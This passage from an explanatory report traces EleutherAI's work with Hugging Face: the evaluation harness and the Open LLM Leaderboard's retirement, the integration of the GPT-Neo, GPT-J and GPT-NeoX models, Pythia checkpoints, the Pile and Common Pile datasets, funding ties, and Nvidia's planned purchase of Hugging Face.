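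The model's responses showed that it often failed to follow the letter format, even on tests where it did well in the other format. Biderman and colleagues point out that if everyone had used letters from the start, they might have concluded that the Pile was a bad dataset and wasted a lot of effort trying to fix it. No format is neutral, and the fairest one may depend on the model. When there is a choice, the harness's developers now follow what model developers agree on, or a clear official implementation if there is no agreement. They explain that model developers are harder to influence than evaluators and often keep their models private, so others have to copy their methods to make a comparison.

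In May 2024, after the dispute, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* reported that developers were still using non-standard prompts for MMLU, which made their scores hard to compare.

### Why the leaderboard closed

By then the leaderboard had other problems. Hugging Face explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that models were reaching baseline human performance on three of its benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. Some newer models also seemed to have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. In June 2024 the company introduced a second version with six harder benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Some models moved by as many as 59 places in the rankings, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models* (2024), an article by the education company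 DeepLearning.AI. The new leader, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, averaged only 43 out of 100.

Harder questions could not remove the incentive to score well on the leaderboard for its own sake. Biderman and colleagues report that some people finetuned models to match the exact format of its tests, including the characters that particular versions of the harness used to separate parts of the text. This could raise a model's score without making it more capable.

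The leaderboard had closed by 14 March 2025, when burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" in a post on Hugging Face's site. He or she recommended several specialised leaderboards maintained by other groups, and argued that sharing the work is more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models, but gives no reason for the closure. The cost of running it and the short useful life of its benchmarks probably both contributed.

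One developer objected, in a reply to burtenshaw, that the remaining leaderboards mostly covered models from large providers, and that people who trained their own had lost a place to compare them. The objection has some merit, because a central leaderboard tested everyone's models with the same code, and separate leaderboards don't guarantee that.

### The harness and its successors in 2026

Development of the harness continued after the leaderboard ended. Version 0.4.12 came out on 11 May 2026, with new benchmarks and support for more ways of running models. The first two names on the release are Lintang Sutawika and Hailey Schoelkopf, who both came to EleutherAI through BigScience. EleutherAI says in its documentation that hundreds of papers have used the harness and that dozens of organisations, including Nvidia and the AI company Cohere, use it internally.

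The release also shows how much upkeep such software needs. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists a correction to GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the code had been damaging answers that contained brackets. Another change stops users from scoring fixed answers with a model in "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. This combination used to fail without warning. The harness's original scoring rule suits these models poorly because it never gives them a chance to reason.

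The software also depends less on Hugging Face's libraries than it once did. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), a basic installation has not included the Transformers library since December 2025, though users can still add it.

Hugging Face has its own evaluation software, lighteval, and publishes a guidebook on evaluation. It also helps others build leaderboards on the Hub. OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026) combines 11 benchmarks for open models in one table, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and vision. In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which lets people other than a model's developer submit scores for display on the model's Hub page.

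The two organisations now work together on evaluation mainly through the EvalEval Coalition, short for "evaluating evaluations", which they host with the University of Edinburgh. The coalition aims to improve how researchers design, document and report evaluations, including those of a model's effects on society. Its current projects began at a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. EleutherAI says it is launching the coalition in partnership with the other two hosts. The three hosts share its working groups on research, infrastructure and organisation.

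The EvalEval Coalition's main answer to the confusion over scores is Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database for evaluation results, which launched in February 2026. A record can contain the individual answers behind a score as well as the score itself. The database is on the Hub and covers more than 22,000 models. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can send a result to Community Evals, so that it appears on the model's page with a link to the full record. The coalition also offers tutorials for EleutherAI's harness and has introduced Evaluation Cards to help readers interpret the results it collects. Unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard, Every Eval Ever accepts results from many programs. Its records can show that two MMLU scores came from different methods, but someone still has to rerun the models to find out how they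 compare.

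## EleutherAI's models and datasets on Hugging Face, and the company's support

EleutherAI released the weights of GPT-Neo on 21 March 2021. Hugging Face's Transformers library supported the model nine days later, so its users could run GPT-Neo with a few lines of code.

Until then, users had to work with EleutherAI's own software. The volunteers had trained GPT-Neo on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, using Mesh TensorFlow, an add-on that splits a large model across many chips. In its first retrospective, EleutherAI describes the add-on as obscure and the work as miserable. The group considered the two finished models practice for much larger ones and left them in storage for months. When it published them on GitHub, it included a notebook for generating text and finetuning the models on new data.

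### What it took to add GPT-Neo

To run a new model, the Transformers library needs a configuration, code for the architecture, the trained weights in a format the code can read, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

The configuration is a short list of settings that fixes the model's size and shape. Hugging Face's *GPT Neo*, an older page of the library's documentation, gives these values for the smaller model:

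| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 24 |
| Numbers representing each token | 2,048 |
| Attention heads per layer | 16 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens |

These settings largely determine the number of parameters. Each layer has about 50.3 million, in four attention matrices of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers and two larger matrices that together hold twice as many as those four. The 24 layers therefore have 1,208 million. The vocabulary adds 103 million and the markers for word positions another 4 million, for a total of about 1.3 billion.

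The architecture code specifies how the computer uses those numbers. GPT-Neo is very similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which the library already supported. The main difference is in attention, the step that determines how much each earlier token matters for the current one. Every layer in GPT-2 can use all the earlier tokens, but alternate layers in GPT-Neo use local attention, limited to the most recent 256 tokens. At position 1,000, for example, a local layer can use only tokens 745 to 1,000.

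This reduces computation on long texts. For a 2,048-token input, an ordinary layer compares about 2.1 million pairs of tokens, while a local layer compares about 490,000. The model can still use distant text because the layers in between have no such limit. OpenAI had described a similar alternation in GPT-3.

The library offers several versions of the same architecture. The basic one returns only the model's internal representation of the text. Another adds the final step that predicts the next token, and a third sorts whole texts into categories based on their last token.

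The weights had to be converted because the library's GPT-Neo code runs on PyTorch, and EleutherAI had used a different framework for training. Converting them meant copying each block of numbers to the right place in the new code, sometimes after rearranging it. Mistakes are easy to miss because a model with one misplaced block may still produce text, but of lower quality. The usual check is to give both versions the same input and compare their outputs.

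The tokenizer was the easiest part. GPT-Neo uses GPT-2's, so the library already had it.

With all four parts in place, this was enough to download the model and generate text:

```python
from transformers import pipeline

generator = pipeline("text-generation", model="EleutherAI/gpt-neo-1.3B")
generator("The tides are caused by")
```

The name in the second line points to EleutherAI's page on the Hub, from which the library fetches the configuration, weights and tokenizer. Users could switch from another model to GPT-Neo by changing little more than the name. Hugging Face's current documentation, *GPT-Neo*, explains how to load the larger model with 4 bits per weight, a later addition to the library. This reduces the model's 2.7 billion weights from about 5.4 gigabytes, at the more common 16 bits, to roughly 1.4.

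Hugging Face credits EleutherAI's GPT-Neo model to Sid Black, Stella Biderman, Leo Gao, Phil Wang and Connor Leahy. It credits the model's addition to the library, which made it easy to use, to "valhalla", the username of Hugging Face engineer Suraj Patil.

### GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

EleutherAI members did more of this work themselves for the next two models.

| Model | Weights released | Added to the library | Main author of the added code |
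|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 30 March 2021 | Suraj Patil, Hugging Face |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 31 August 2021 | Stella Biderman, EleutherAI |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 24 May 2022 | Jason Phang, EleutherAI |

Hugging Face's maintainers still reviewed the code before accepting it, so the last two additions also took some of the company's time.

Ben Wang, who announced GPT-J-6B, said it performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size. EleutherAI had trained it on TPUs with new software, Mesh Transformer JAX, so its weights also needed converting. At release, people could try it in an online demo that took up to a minute to respond, or run it in a notebook.

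GPT-J-6B's architecture differs from GPT-Neo's in two main ways. The first is rotary position encoding, which BigScience later tested for BLOOM but decided against. To judge how relevant one token is to another, a model compares two lists of numbers, one for each token. Rotary encoding treats pairs of these numbers as points on a plane and rotates them by an angle that grows with the token's position. Tokens at positions m and n are rotated by mθ and nθ, and the result of the comparison depends on the difference, (m − n)θ, which reflects how far apart the tokens are, wherever they appear in the text. GPT-J-6B applies this to a quarter of the numbers.

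The second change is to the order of operations. A layer normally applies attention first and then passes the result through a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In GPT-J-6B, both steps start from the same input x, and the layer adds up their results:

output = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x)

(This leaves out a step that rescales the input.) A model spread over many chips can run faster because neither step has to wait for the other.

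GPT-NeoX-20B keeps both changes. The main new feature for users was its tokenizer, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile. It can represent several consecutive spaces as one token, so indented code takes fewer tokens than with GPT-2's tokenizer. EleutherAI had already trained this model in PyTorch, but the weights were split across processors and had to be recombined. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 40 gigabytes, more than consumer graphics cards could hold at the time.

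Phang's code also let the library run the Pythia models without another integration, because those models have the same architecture.

### Downloads and Pythia's checkpoints

EleutherAI had not expected much interest in models as small as GPT-Neo, but its first retrospective, from July 2021, mentions over 100,000 downloads from the Hub. EleutherAI says on its current website that its models have been downloaded over 100 million times.

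The two figures are not directly comparable, since the website does not say that all of these downloads came from the Hub. Neither figure is a count of users, because a program that fetches a model each time it starts on a new machine can account for many downloads. The figures are evidence that the models are used a lot, but not of how many people use them.

Pythia needed more from the Hub than a place to put finished models, because its purpose required copies from many stages of training. For each model, EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints:

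- one from before training
- ten from the first 512 training steps, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on
- one from every 1,000th step up to step 143,000

The early checkpoints are closer together because a model changes fastest at the start of training. Each model has one page on the Hub, and each checkpoint is a separate branch (a parallel version of the files). To load the model as it was after 3,000 steps, a user adds `revision="step3000"` to the usual loading command. Without this, the library loads the final version.

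A researcher can thus find out roughly when a model learned a fact or skill by running the same test on successive checkpoints. EleutherAI also published the order in which the models saw their training data, so the researcher can check what text the model saw just before it learned the fact or skill. Few groups could afford to produce such a series of checkpoints. Storing the series is also demanding, because the checkpoints of the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, take up about 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

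### The Pile and the Common Pile

EleutherAI's dataset the Pile had its own page on the Hugging Face Hub, but most of the text was stored on The Eye, a volunteer-run archive. The page held a script that downloaded the files from there. Users could load the dataset through Hugging Face's software, but they depended on The Eye to keep the files online.

One of the Pile's 22 sources was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that the developer Shawn Presser had assembled from a site that shared pirated copies. Books3 made up roughly an eighth of the Pile.

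In the summer of 2023, the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents publishers and other rights holders, demanded the removal of Books3, and The Eye took it down. Hugging Face also disabled a separate page for Books3 on the Hub, citing reports of copyright infringement. The original download of the complete Pile disappeared as well, so the script on the Hub could no longer download it. Other people have since uploaded partial copies, including one that omits both Books3 and several other sources likely to be under copyright. Hugging Face's current documentation for GPT-Neo still links to the Pile's page.

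The models trained on the Pile stayed on the Hub, but they became less useful for research because much of their value was that outsiders could examine the training data. People who had already downloaded the Pile could still examine it, but others no longer had an official source for the whole dataset.

The Common Pile was an attempt to build a large dataset without this problem. It has about 8 terabytes of text, ten times as much as the Pile, from 30 sources. It includes only public domain and openly licensed works, such as research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. The post about version 0.1 on EleutherAI's website is dated 15 June 2025. The dataset is on the Hub, this time with its files.

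The team also trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens of it. They performed about as well as Meta's early LLaMA models of the same size trained with similar compute. This is good evidence that openly licensed text can produce a capable model at that scale, but it does not show that the same would work for today's largest models, which need far more text.

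Hugging Face staff contributed to the Common Pile, although it was not a company project. Colin Raffel, one of the project's leaders, held positions at both Hugging Face and a university. Guilherme Penedo, Loubna Ben Allal and Elie Bakouch, who worked on datasets and models at the company, were also among the paper's 27 authors. Other authors came from EleutherAI, universities and other research organisations. As with BigScience, the author list does not show how much of the work each organisation did.

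### Hugging Face's support for EleutherAI

Hugging Face has also given EleutherAI money. When the group announced in March 2023 that it was becoming a non-profit institute, its retrospective mentioned only "a mix of charitable donations and grants". Biderman, posting on Reddit as StellaAthena, named the donors as Hugging Face, Stability AI, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs, Canva and the investor Nat Friedman. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the same six.

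None of these announcements states how much Hugging Face or any other donor gave. Biderman's thanks to the donors for making EleutherAI's work possible could cover earlier gifts and computing time as well as money for the institute. CoreWeave, for instance, had provided the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B. The best evidence that Hugging Face gave money comes from Shivanshu Purohit, then EleutherAI's head of engineering, who told The NonProfit Times that becoming a non-profit had allowed the group to receive funding from the company.

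The money mattered because EleutherAI's volunteers had been doing research on top of full-time jobs. EleutherAI said that with the new funding, more than 20 regular contributors could work on research full-time. Hugging Face was one of several backers, so it was only partly responsible for this change. In 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that EleutherAI had grants from Hugging Face, Stability AI, Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face grant was new or the earlier one. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff.

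Raffel was on the institute's first board of directors. EleutherAI introduced him as being from the University of North Carolina, but he was also a faculty researcher at Hugging Face, one of the institute's donors, according to a speaker biography, Vector Institute's *Colin Raffel*. There is no sign that he represented the company on the board, and his work with EleutherAI members in BigScience is enough to explain his appointment. He has since moved to the University of Toronto, and CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, still described him as a Hugging Face researcher in May 2026. His Hub profile, Hugging Face's *Colin Raffel*, lists Hugging Face, EleutherAI, BigScience and the Common Pile among his organisations.

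Hugging Face hosts EleutherAI's public models and datasets on the Hub free of charge, as it does for almost anyone. This is very valuable to a small non-profit, particularly with files as large as Pythia's. The company benefits too, because popular models bring people to its platform.

Hugging Face staff have contributed time to several shared projects, including the Common Pile, the EvalEval Coalition and GPT-Neo, which Patil worked on. These contributions are easier to trace than the company's financial support, but nobody has published an estimate of the hours or their value.

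### Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face

The terms of this support could change if Hugging Face gets a new owner. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the company for $12,930,300,000 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The amount is presumably a joke, because 129303 is the Unicode number for the hugging-face emoji.

About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention programme, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The companies had not completed the deal as of 4 December 2026, and it still needs regulators' approval. They expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to a regulatory filing reported by Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in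 November did not change this plan.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and keep supporting other companies' chips and cloud services. Nvidia has an interest in keeping that promise, since much of the platform's value comes from how many people use it. But Nvidia also sells the chips that most of those people use, and it describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub. It could favour its own products without openly excluding competitors, for example by ranking its models higher in search results or making its own chips easier to use.

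The US Justice Department is looking into similar concerns. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to harm rivals. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and the department declined to comment. The questions do not mean it will try to block the deal.

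For EleutherAI, the more practical questions are whether large files will stay free to host and whether Hugging Face will keep giving money and staff time to outside research. Huang addressed neither in his announcement. EleutherAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the deal, and its website still presents Hugging Face as a partner in the EvalEval Coalition without mentioning Nvidia.

EleutherAI could move its models off Hugging Face. Their licences allow anyone to copy and host them elsewhere, and the weights would work just as well. Replacing the links to the Hub in years of papers, tutorials and software would be harder.
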